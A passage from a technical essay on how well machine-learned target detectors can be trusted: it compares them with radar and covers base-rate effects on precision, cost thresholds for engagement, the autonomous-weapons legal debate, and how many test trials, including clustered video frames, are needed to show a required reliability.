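Since d can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall figure lies between 85.5 and 95.5 percent. If the test covered only 70 percent of the targets, the range would be 66.5 to 96.5 percent. Further tests in the same conditions would make the 95 percent estimate more precise but would not narrow the range of d. The buyer may not know the share of untested conditions either.

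### The reply from conventional sensors

Supporters of the sensor view can accept nearly all of this. Radars and navigation instruments also make systematic errors, through clutter, multipath, bias and drift, and engineers cannot tell from a test in calm weather how a radar will perform in a storm. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, already covers the risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capability, as the National Academies explain. A detector that misses a well-camouflaged truck is failing in this way.

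Some of the critics' numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The National Academies compare the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly require. But a radar with a 90 percent detection probability is even further from one in a billion, and nobody concludes that radar is unfit for use. The classifier's accuracy is also measured on single images, whereas the safety requirement applies to a whole system. The committee recommends closing the gap through system design, for example by adding radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails.

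Kuntz makes part of the sensor argument herself when she writes that every algorithm, like every measurement, probably has an error margin, and that when several algorithms contribute to one result, their errors often cancel. She worries about cases where the errors all go in the same direction. In her example, experienced soldiers who have served in the villages with the most guerrillas label photographs of everyday objects as suspect or harmless. Because of where they served, they mark many objects as suspect. The model trained on their labels is then used to help plan a search in a quiet village, where it raises the alarm far too often.

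Suppose half of the objects in the soldiers' villages belonged to guerrillas, and a certain appearance was twice as common among those objects as among harmless ones. A well-calibrated model would give an object with that appearance a 0.67 probability of belonging to guerrillas. In a new village where only one object in twenty belongs to guerrillas, the model would still give it 0.67, but the true probability would be just under 10 percent. The error affects every object in the village, and taking more photographs would not help. But if the army knows roughly how common guerrilla objects are there, it can correct all the scores with a simple formula, much as a radar processor adjusts its threshold to the background.

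Other examples concern interpreting an object more than detecting it. Kuntz imagines a detector that correctly identifies Russian tanks on a battlefield where a US ally is also using them. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a site that matches a pattern from past enemy activity but has since become a civilian supply centre. These mistakes could be deadly, but they aren't unique to learned detectors, since an infrared sight also shows a Russian tank without showing which side is using it.

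### Knowing in advance where errors will occur

One difference survives the reply. Radar engineers can often calculate where a systematic error will occur before anyone has observed it. Over a calm sea, for example, reflections make a low-flying aircraft fade from the display at ranges of about

R = 2 · h₁ · h₂ / (n · λ)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft, λ is the wavelength, and n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an antenna 20 metres above the water, an aircraft at 50 metres and a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the aircraft will fade at about 20, 10 and 6.7 kilometres. (The formula ignores the curvature of the earth.) It also points to a remedy. At a wavelength of 8 centimetres the first two gaps move to 25 and 12.5 kilometres, so a radar that uses both wavelengths can see the aircraft on one when it fades on the other.

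No comparable formula exists for a learned detector. According to Stadelmann and colleagues, developers cannot predict from theory how well a particular model will do at a task. They measure its performance on examples held back from training and assume that future inputs will resemble them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are very accurate under training conditions often fail unexpectedly in real use. Carchidi cites them to support the claim that there is no established theory of how deep networks generalise to new data. The National Academies point out that the theory that does exist traditionally assumes a single, unchanging population of inputs and no longer holds when that population changes. Even when the assumption is met, the theory typically gives an upper limit on the average error and does not identify which images the model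 will get wrong.

Physics still limits what a learned detector can do, because it governs the camera that supplies the images. If each pixel covers one ten-thousandth of a radian, a tank 2.5 metres high spans five pixels at five kilometres and only one at 25 kilometres. No software could reliably recognise a tank from one pixel, so an engineer can predict failure at that distance whatever the training data. At 500 metres the tank spans 50 pixels and a person would recognise it easily. The detector may still miss it because the training examples didn't include its background or an unusual paint scheme. The engineer could not predict that error from the optics and would have to find it by testing.

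Learned detectors differ from radar in degree, as the history of sea clutter showed. But because clutter models are based on physical causes, radar engineers know which changes at sea should prompt new measurements. By contrast, a developer whose detector has failed on a new paint scheme may learn little about which other paint schemes will make it fail.

Mathematical proof might eventually supply some of the missing theory. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every small change to an image, which would cover images that nobody has tested. At the end of 2024 the National Academies committee judged that these methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, because the benchmarks consisted of small networks and tiny images. The proofs also tend to cover simple changes to pixel values, and the changes caused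 by rain or a different season are much harder to define mathematically.

### Warning signs

A detector with unpredictable weak spots would be less dangerous if it could signal when it had reached one. One method is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The two functions fitted to the parabola, for example, differ by about 0.1 at 1.5, where both are nearly right, and by about 50 at 7, where both are badly wrong. But models trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. If they all learned to rely on bare branches, they may all miss the tank in spring.

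Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The developer chooses a probability, such as 99 percent, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the true label that often. A clear photograph of a squirrel may produce one label and a confusing one several, so a large set is a sign that the image is difficult. The 99 percent applies to images from the same population as those the developer used to calibrate the method. In a new population, the sets may omit the true label more often without getting larger, so the user may get no warning.

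Novelty detectors address the problem directly by looking for inputs unlike the training data, but they have a similar weakness. The National Academies explain that they are valid only if the training data already vary in all the important ways that new inputs will, and that developers cannot check this before the system enters service. Stadelmann and colleagues add that methods for measuring uncertainty often need extra computing power and expertise, and that many existing systems lack such methods. They consider these methods useful but say models can still give wrong answers with high confidence.

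When a detector fails, its developers can collect examples of the new condition and retrain it, just as a sixth point at x = 7 would determine that c is zero in the parabola example. Dietterich recommends a permanent cycle in which the operators detect new situations, collect data, retrain the system and validate it again. They need to validate it again because retraining can change the detector's answers in conditions it used to handle well. Developers have to measure these changes, whereas a radar engineer can usually calculate the effects of changing one threshold.

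The table compares the two kinds of sensor on the points so far.

| | Conventional sensor, such as a radar | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Receiver noise, clutter, reflections, faults in the instrument | Limits of the sensor that supplies the data, plus gaps and misleading patterns in the training examples |
| How engineers know the distribution of errors | From physics for noise and geometry, from measurement for clutter | Almost entirely from measurement, and only for the conditions in the test |
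| Repeatability | Noise varies from one look to the next, while bias and reflections persist | The same input gives the same output, and similar inputs often share an error |
| Warning signs | Rising background power, or disagreement between spare measurements | Low scores, disagreement between models, or an alarm from a novelty detector, any of which may be absent when the input is unfamiliar |
| Remedy | Adjust the threshold, recalibrate, or change the frequency | Collect new examples, retrain and test again, or limit use to tested conditions |

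Supporters and critics of the sensor view agree on much of this table. They disagree on several points of fact:

- How far a second look, sensor or model corrects the mistakes of the first. The sensor view relies on such backup, while its critics expect many errors to recur.
- Whether accuracy in a test carries over to the field. Supporters think a careful specification of operating conditions can make it do so. Critics doubt that anyone can list the conditions that matter.
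- How reliably a safety monitor can recognise conditions that the detector handles badly.
- How easily an opponent can find and exploit gaps in the training data, compared with jamming or deceiving a conventional sensor.
- Whether human operators catch the errors that remain. Stadelmann and colleagues expect these errors to look absurd to a person, which would make them easier to spot, but only if the operator is still paying attention.

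## How a required accuracy is derived from the mission

The accuracy a detector needs differs from one mission to the next, and it affects how much the disagreements over learned detectors matter. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time can save an intelligence team weeks of work and still be unfit to aim a weapon. Before setting a required accuracy, a planner needs to know how common real targets are and the consequences of a wrong report or a missed target.

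### When targets are rare

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road and 100 of them are military targets. A detector finds 95 percent of the targets, which is 95 vehicles. Its false-alarm probability is 5 percent, so it also reports 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 reports are correct, a precision of 16 percent.

An intelligence team might find this detector very useful. If an analyst needs one minute per vehicle, checking all 10,000 would take about 167 hours. Checking only the 590 reported vehicles would take less than ten hours, and they include all but five of the targets. But a weapon that used the same detector and attacked every reported vehicle would make 495 wrongful attacks, or about five out of every six attacks.

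The low precision comes from the 99 ordinary vehicles on the road for every target. If π is the share of vehicles that are targets, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm probability, then

precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

With the detection probability fixed at 95 percent, the formula gives these values:

| Share of vehicles that are targets | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
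|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 49% |

A developer who tested the detector on a collection in which half the vehicles were targets would get the results in the top row, and could truthfully report that 95 percent of its alarms were correct. A buyer who used the same detector on the road would get the results in the third row.

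Cutting the false-alarm probability to 0.1 percent leaves about ten false reports on the road instead of 495 and raises precision to 91 percent. A higher threshold alone will rarely achieve this, because it also rejects real targets. To keep finding 95 percent of them, the developer needs a better detector or a second source of information. A buyer who wants 95 percent of reports to be correct needs an even lower false-alarm probability, about one in 2,000, or one in 20,000 if only one vehicle in 1,000 is a target.

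### What each mistake costs

Precision tells a commander how many reports are wrong, but not how many wrong reports are tolerable. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that an object is a target, C_false the cost of attacking something that is not a target, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real target alone. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

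(1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of a wrongful action compared with a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-fiftieth | 2% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

Anyone who sets the threshold at 95 percent is treating a wrongful engagement as 19 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody has discussed the ratio. Many people would consider 19 far too low for an attack on a truck that might be full of refugees.

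For air defence, that threshold may be far too high. Kuntz cites estimates of $40,000 to $60,000 for each interceptor that Israel's Iron Dome fires at short-range missiles. If planners put the harm from a missile landing in a town at $5 million, a $50,000 interceptor is worth firing whenever the chance of a real threat is above about 1 percent. This assumes that interceptors are plentiful and that the object on the radar could not be an aircraft with people aboard. Kuntz notes that a large enough attack would saturate any such defence. As the stock runs down, the threshold should rise, because a wasted shot may leave a later missile unopposed.

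The rule also assumes that the only choices are to attack or do nothing, but there is often time for another look. Frueh gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down and takes more pictures when its detector is unsure. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful attack as 19, and a second look that settles the question as 0.1. Attacking at once then has the lowest expected loss only if the probability that the object is a valid target is above 99.5 percent, and ignoring the object does only if it is below 10 percent. Between those values, a second look is the best choice. The 95 percent threshold applies only when a second look is impossible, as it may be in the last seconds of a missile's flight.

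In practice, p has to come from the detector's confidence score, which must be corrected for the local share of targets, like the scores in Kuntz's quiet village. If the developers calibrated the detector on the collection in which half the vehicles were targets, a score of 0.95 means a probability of only 16 percent on the road. A commander who chose 0.95 as the threshold in order to rate a wrongful attack as 19 times as bad as a miss, and then attacked at that score, would in effect be rating it as one-fifth as bad.

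### From a limit on the system to a figure for the model

The cost rule applies to a single decision, but engineers also have to work out how well a model must perform for the whole system to stay within a limit over thousands of decisions. Pai's requirements for the runway-sign camera, at most two missed signs in 10,000 and 90 percent recall on each image, are derived in five steps.

1. Safety assessors rate a faulty alert as a “minor” failure, because the pilots are also watching for the signs. Civil aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
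2. Over a four-hour flight, that comes to four in 1,000. The assessors give missed signs one-tenth of that budget, and with two signs on an average flight this leaves two in 10,000 for each.
3. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 15 metres per second. With three seconds for the pilot to react and firm braking after that, it needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to start detecting the sign at 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The detector processes twelve images in that time.
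4. Since the software needs six detections to confirm a sign, seven misses make the system fail.
5. If m is the probability of a miss on one image and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. This sum reaches two in 10,000 when m is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the limit at 10 percent to leave a margin, which gives the required recall of 90 percent.

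A different decision rule would have given a different requirement. Pai finds workable rules that need five to seven detections, with recall between about 82 and 91 percent. The five-detection rule would accept a weaker detector but also produce more false alerts. If the detector wrongly reports a sign in 5 percent of images that contain none, and errors are independent, the six-detection rule would produce a false alert in about one in 90,000 sets of twelve images, compared with about one in 5,400 for the five-detection rule. Pai leaves false detections for later work and concedes that the current requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

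The derivation also assumes a working camera, no objects that resemble the sign, and a stable mix of images over the system's life. The first step, rating the severity of a failure, matters at least as much as these assumptions. The limit can be this loose because a pilot is the main safeguard. If the camera were the only protection against a collision, the assessors would rate a failure as more severe, and every later figure would be stricter.

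George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, repeats the committee's point in Frueh's article that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems require error rates of one in a billion. A 5 percent error rate is 50 million times higher.

The formula in step 5 easily closes this gap, but it again assumes independent errors. Under that assumption, the system would miss about one sign in two million at 95 percent recall per image, and fewer than one in a billion at 98 percent. But a detector could work perfectly except on one approach in 1,000, when low sun makes it miss the sign in all twelve images. Its recall per image would be 99.9 percent, far better than Pai requires, yet it would miss signs five times as often as the limit allows.

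Pai lists separate requirements for single images and for whole signs, and this detector meets only the one for single images. A buyer whose contract included only that 90 percent requirement would have to accept the detector.

For a weapon, the calculation must start from false alarms. Suppose a commander will accept at most a 1 percent chance of a wrongful attack on a mission during which the weapon's detector examines 2,000 civilian vehicles. Dividing 1 percent by 2,000 gives a permitted false-alarm probability of five in a million per vehicle. The detector in the road example has a false-alarm probability 10,000 times higher. The calculation is valid even if errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can never exceed the sum of the chances for each vehicle. However, the false-alarm probability must be the average for the vehicles on that mission, and testers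 would need a very large trial to demonstrate a figure so small.

A military can meet such a limit by improving the model or by restricting where the system operates. Pappas observes that safety engineers restrict a system's operating domain until the system is safe enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. In the weapon example, a commander could restrict the mission to an area where the detector would meet 20 civilian vehicles instead of 2,000. The permitted false-alarm probability would then rise a hundredfold, to five in 10,000, which is still demanding.

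### Raising the required confidence near civilians

Kuntz proposes that the required confidence of a targeting algorithm be “dialable”, so that commanders can set it higher where civilians and soldiers may be mixed together and lower, though still at a robust level, where only military people and equipment are present. In her example, a commander using an algorithm to attack an isolated military base may need to raise the setting if he learns that pupils from a civilian school are visiting. Each algorithm's documentation would give its standard level and the circumstances in which commanders on the scene could change it.

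She would accept less accuracy for screening. She describes algorithms that search millions of hours of video for objects resembling improvised explosive devices. Analysts review the candidates without severe time pressure before anyone decides that one is a bomb. A false alarm takes a few minutes of their time, while a miss could lead to deaths on a patrol, so the cost rule also favours a low threshold here.

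The rule shows roughly how far a commander should adjust the threshold. If the school visit makes a wrongful engagement five times as bad, a cost ratio of 19 becomes 95 and the threshold rises from 95 to 99 percent. But the visit also changes the mix of people and vehicles on the base. A detector calibrated for a base without civilians will give scores that are too high, so the commander has to correct the scores as well as raise the threshold, and accept that the system will miss more real targets.

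A dial of this kind is useful only if a setting of 99 percent corresponds to about 99 percent accuracy in the field. A detector that has learned to recognise tanks by bare branches may give a school bus in a winter wood a score of 0.99, and raising the setting would not prevent the error. Kuntz recognises the broader problem, and her main complaint is that the Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate an algorithm will be in a new operation. She would keep algorithms from identifying targets in a firing network until the department has those tools.

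The setting also does not protect civilians near a real target. The detector may correctly identify a missile launcher while the pupils are standing beside it. Kuntz leaves that problem to a later stage, when people or software choose a weapon for each target and try to limit harm to civilians. She warns that the situation can change in between, for instance if a group of travellers reaches a target that was isolated when someone approved it.

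### Whether any error rate can justify an attack

Humanitarian critics object to the idea that a commander could decide whether to use a system on accuracy alone. In *No weapon, technology or method of war*, her address to the UN Security Council as president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Spoljaric (2026) argues that nothing used in war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and all autonomous weapons that target people.

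International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that deciding whether to attack therefore involves more than identifying a target. A soldier who has surrendered may be wearing the same uniform as one who is still fighting. If a detector trained to find soldiers reported him, testers would count the report as a hit, but shooting him would be a crime. Similarly, a tank looks much the same in an empty field and beside a block of flats, but attacking it beside the flats would put more civilians at risk.

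Developers could try to narrow this gap by training a detector to recognise raised hands or count people near a vehicle. But Kuntz reports that humanitarians fear algorithms may learn the usual signs of a legitimate target and still be unable to handle complications, such as a fighter who is a child. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because someone must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military value of a particular attack, and that value depends on the commander's plans as well as on what the camera sees.

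The rest of the ICRC's case, as Kuntz quotes it, is a concern about the loss of “human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity” in decisions over life and death, which would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake. Better test results might change the minds of people who object only to unpredictability, but they give people who share this concern no reason to change theirs.

The usual reply is that existing law already covers these problems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, takes this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission judges that autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use. It adds that more accurate target recognition could help armed forces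 distinguish civilians from combatants.

Kuntz agrees that new prohibitions are unnecessary. She thinks the law already requires predictability, because commanders cannot judge distinction or proportionality without understanding a weapon's likely effects. The ICRC's wording would also ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently explain, and she fears some states would read this as a ban on neural networks, which are accurate but hard to interpret. She also argues that carefully approving an algorithm before a battle may be a more meaningful form of human control than making a hurried decision during it.

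This reply depends on evidence about error rates. The commission's judgement covers only properly tested systems, and Kuntz writes that neither military effectiveness nor compliance with the law can be assured without better tools for predicting accuracy. A commander can apply existing law to a learned detector only if he knows enough about its errors. If the detector's performance in the field is largely unknown, he cannot know whether the attack is lawful, and the two sides should agree that he must not rely on the detector.

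The law sets no percentage for an attacker to aim for. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold. Under the cost rule, one fixed figure would fit badly because the threshold changes with the consequences of each mistake. But the rule can't replace the law. It would approve an attack on a probable civilian if missing a real target would be harmful enough, and the law forbids attacking civilians on that basis.

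Some of the ICRC's proposals would make the engineering easier by restricting the domain in which a system operates, as safety engineers do. For autonomous weapons that do not target people, the ICRC wants limits on the area, the duration and the kinds of target, and possibly a rule that no civilians or civilian objects may be present. If such limits left the earlier detector, which detects 95 percent of targets and falsely reports 5 percent of other vehicles, with 100 targets and only 50 other vehicles, it would make two or three false reports. Its precision would rise from 16 to 97 percent with no change to the model.

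Kuntz thinks such limits would hamper the military too much, because they would rule out autonomous attacks in most places where soldiers and civilians are mixed. She also describes a drone that follows a container of biological weapons until it can destroy the container without spreading the contents. That mission might protect many civilians, but nobody could fix its area or duration in advance. The example is a good argument for an exception but a weaker one against the limits in general, because few missions resemble it and the detector's precision would fall in every mixed area where the army used it.

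Governments have not settled the dispute. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

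## How many tests it takes to show that a target is met

Suppose a buyer requires a detection probability of 95 percent, and the detector finds 95 of 100 targets in a trial. This result does not show that the detector meets the requirement. A detector that finds only 90 percent of targets in the long run would find at least 95 in about one such trial in 17, and one that finds 98 percent would find 95 or fewer in about one in 20.

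### The range behind a score

A confidence interval gives the range of true detection probabilities consistent with a test result. For 95 detections in 100 attempts, the lower end is the probability at which a score of 95 or more would occur in 2.5 percent of tests, and the upper end is the probability at which a score of 95 or less would be equally rare. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Cleaveland and colleagues used for their braking car, gives an exact 95 percent interval of 88.7 to 98.4 percent.

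A larger trial narrows the confidence interval but may still not show that the detector meets a 95 percent target. A score of 950 out of 1,000 gives an interval of 93.5 to 96.3 percent, which includes values below the target. If the true detection probability is exactly 95 percent, no trial, however large, will reliably show that the detector meets the target. The maker therefore has to build a detector that exceeds the target, and the smaller the margin, the larger the trial has to be.

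Many evaluators use a quicker calculation that assumes the score follows a bell curve. For 95 out of 100, it gives 90.7 to 99.3 percent, so the lower end is two points too high. For 100 out of 100, it gives a range of zero width, as if the trial had proved the detector perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and many field trials are smaller than that.

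### Trials without a failure

The simplest way to demonstrate a target is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the system only if it never fails. Let R be the required reliability, here the detection probability, and C the confidence level. If trials are independent, a system with reliability R succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. The buyer wants a system that only just reaches R to pass no more often than 1 − C, so

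Rⁿ = 1 − C

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, n is 58.4, which means 59 trials. The same reasoning works if the buyer allows a failure or two, except that the formula then has to add up the probabilities of zero, one and two failures. These are the numbers of trials at 95 percent confidence:

| Reliability to be shown | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
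|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

For high reliabilities, the first column is close to three divided by the permitted failure rate, so each extra nine makes the trial about ten times as large. Lowering the confidence level shrinks the trial by a much smaller factor. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained control software, requires 45 trials to show 95 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

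Testers have to measure false alarms in a separate trial, with non-targets. The weapon in the earlier example could have a false-alarm probability of at most five in a million per civilian vehicle. To show this at 95 percent confidence, testers would have to present about 600,000 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm. Tests of road vehicles involve the same difficulty. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses an estimate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres for human drivers. Showing at 95 percent confidence that a vehicle matches this rate would take about 750 million kilometres of test driving without a fatal accident. The tolerance that the paper derives for perception errors is at least 20 times stricter.

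### The buyer's risk and the maker's risk

In a trial, the buyer risks accepting a system that falls short of the reliability target, and the maker risks having a good system rejected. The zero-failure rule controls only the buyer's risk. A detector with a true detection rate of 99 percent passes the 59-trial test with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55 percent, so the test rejects it almost half the time.

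Allowing some failures makes a good detector more likely to pass without making a bad one more likely to be accepted, but it requires more tests. The table gives the probability of passing for three detectors.

| Plan | True rate 95% | True rate 97% | True rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no failures | 5% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 trials, up to one failure | 5% | 23% | 76% |
| 124 trials, up to two failures | 5% | 28% | 87% |
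| 181 trials, up to four failures | 5% | 37% | 96% |

Test planners usually choose the maker's risk (the chance that a good system fails) as well as the buyer's risk (the chance that a bad one passes). *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates how much data is needed for a good system to have an 80 percent chance of passing. By that standard, a detector with a true rate of 99 percent needs 124 trials, one at 97 percent needs roughly 600, and one at 96 percent needs roughly 2,700. If a detector only slightly exceeds the requirement, its maker may find it cheaper to improve the detector than to pay for the trials.

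The reliability demonstration guide from ASTM, a standards organisation, follows the same order. The requirement and the confidence value come first, and the plan then fixes the sample size and the number of failures allowed. The order matters because a maker who can repeat a failed test is more likely to pass than the table indicates. Given three attempts at the 59-trial test, a detector with a true success rate of exactly 95 percent has a 14 percent chance of passing at least once.

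A detector can also pass by reporting almost everything. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, applied the rule to software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the threshold so that the software flagged every minor in the test, then counted the adults it also flagged. With 60 simulated minors it flagged 18 percent of adults, and with 600 it flagged 29 percent, because a single minor with a very high age estimate pushed up the threshold. A military buyer who demands zero misses should therefore fix the threshold before the trial and limit the false alarms allowed at that threshold.

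### Stopping early and using earlier evidence

Testers can save trials by checking the results as they come in. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out the standard method during the Second World War. After each trial, the tester calculates how likely the results so far would be with a good system and with a bad one, and stops when one likelihood is 19 times the other. If "good" means 99 percent and "bad" means 95 percent, the system passes after 72 straight successes, and each failure adds about 40 trials. The system is rejected if it fails three times within the first 48 trials. On average, the test takes about 110 trials for the good system and about 80 for the bad one, compared with 181 in a fixed plan with similar risks of error.

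The main objection to sequential testing is that field trials don't happen in random order. A team may test in a clear desert on Monday and not reach a foggy valley until Thursday. Stopping on Tuesday would save money, but the test would include no trials in fog. Sequential testing works better in a laboratory, where software can draw images at random from the whole collection, than on a firing range.

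Bayesian methods reduce the number of trials needed by using what the buyer already knows. The buyer first states a degree of belief about the system's reliability, called a prior, and then updates it after each trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, warn that an unrepresentative prior can make an assessment far too pessimistic or dangerously optimistic. They develop a cautious version in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and worst-case assumptions cover the rest.

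For example, a buyer may be 50 percent confident, after seeing the laboratory results, that the detector misses no more than 1 percent of targets. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the other 50 percent of the probability is on a miss rate just above the permitted 5 percent. Each successful detection then multiplies the odds that the detector meets the requirement by 0.99/0.95, so the buyer needs 72 in a row to reach 95 percent confidence. A buyer who starts at 80 percent needs 38, and one who starts at 20 percent needs 106.

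So the saving depends on a number that the buyer has to defend, usually with evidence from the maker's tests of an earlier version or on cleaner images. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, still want testers to pool such evidence. The US military runs contractor, developmental and operational tests separately, with different organisations and different degrees of realism, and each has too little data. But they say the field still has to establish methods for combining the results for learned systems. Until it does, a buyer who gives laboratory successes the same weight as field successes is assuming that the system works as well in the field as in the laboratory, which the trial was supposed to check.

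### Why video frames are not separate trials

Every number so far depends on the trials being independent. Video frames, such as those from Pai's runway camera, are not independent because neighbouring frames look much alike.

Statisticians measure this similarity by the correlation within a clip, ρ. At ρ = 0, two frames from one clip are no more alike in their outcomes than two frames from different clips. At ρ = 1, the detector gets each clip entirely right or entirely wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With n frames in total and m frames in each clip,

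effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

A set of 1,000 frames from 20 clips has 50 frames per clip. If ρ is 0.5, the set is equivalent to 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39, independent trials.

| Frames | Clips | Frames per clip | Effective sample at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 333 |

The amount of evidence grows in proportion to the number of clips, but hardly at all with their length. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the limit on how much evidence a single group of correlated observations can provide. At ρ = 0.5, a clip of any length counts for at most two independent trials.

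Without the correction, a score of 950 out of 1,000 frames puts the detection probability between 93.5 and 96.3 percent. With an effective sample of 39, the range is about 83 to 99 percent. Even if the detector had made no mistakes in those 1,000 frames, 39 effective trials would be too few to show a detection probability of at least 95 percent, which takes 59.

The value of ρ varies so much that testers have to measure it. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, grouping about 27,000 trials by the 704 videos they came from widened the confidence intervals by a factor of up to 2.12, which implies a ρ of about 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on maintenance questions with about 45 variants of each rule. Its ρ averages 0.9, so several thousand questions give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. *Beyond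 Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides formulas for choosing the size of a trial with clustered data, using a small pilot to estimate ρ.

Another approach avoids estimating ρ by resampling whole clips. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents off beaches, has 71 test videos. It draws 71 videos at random from this set, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this 1,000 times to see how much the score varies. It resamples whole videos because models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video. When comparing two models, it scores both on the same draw, so that an unusually hard set of videos affects both equally. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which uses aerial video, keeps each visible-light clip together with its infrared partner and all twelve questions about the pair when resampling. This method can't show the uncertainty in a score when there are no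 errors, because every draw then scores 100 percent. A test with no failures still needs the exact formula, with each clip counted as one trial.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a learned detector for laser-scanner data kept wrong detections below set limits when distance, weather or the dataset changed. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a clear answer when they counted each frame as independent, but only five did when they counted whole recorded sequences instead.

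Patel and Jung used two standard public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, which supplied nearly 10,000 test frames but only 45 drives and 150 scenes. Each dataset has far too few independent sequences to show a limit of 1 percent, which takes at least 299 to choose the detector's threshold and another 368 to test it. The second number is larger because they allow only half as much error probability in that step.

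Salako and Zhao also find that assessors who doubt that trials are independent should, in some situations, be less confident after a long run without failures than after a run with a few. A perfect record may mean that the system is excellent, but it may also mean that the trials were all much the same.

### A target for every combination of conditions

A detector that scores 95 percent overall may find nearly everything in clear weather and very little in fog. A buyer can prevent this by requiring 95 percent in each combination of conditions, but the number of trials rises quickly. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and three ranges make 27 combinations, which need 1,593 trials at 59 each. If all 27 results must hold together at 95 percent confidence, splitting the permitted error as in the braking experiment raises the number to 123 per combination, or 3,321 in total.

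The maker's risk is nearly 100 percent even for a detector that finds 99 percent of targets in every combination, because it would have to succeed 1,593 times in a row, and its chance of doing so is about one in nine million. To reduce that risk, the buyer has to allow some failures in each combination, which makes the trial even larger.

Designed experiments reduce the number by making each trial count for several conditions at once. The plan below uses nine of the 27 combinations.

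| | Desert | Farmland | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km |
| Rain | 2 km | 3 km | 1 km |
| Fog | 3 km | 1 km | 2 km |

Each kind of weather appears once with each terrain and once with each range, and each terrain appears once with each range. At 20 trials per cell, the plan requires 180 trials, 60 for each weather, terrain and range. If no trial fails, the buyer can claim 95 percent for any single condition, such as fog, forest or three kilometres, as an average over the cells tested with that condition. A statistical model fitted to the results, such as the logistic curve in the braking experiment, can then estimate performance in the 18 untested combinations.

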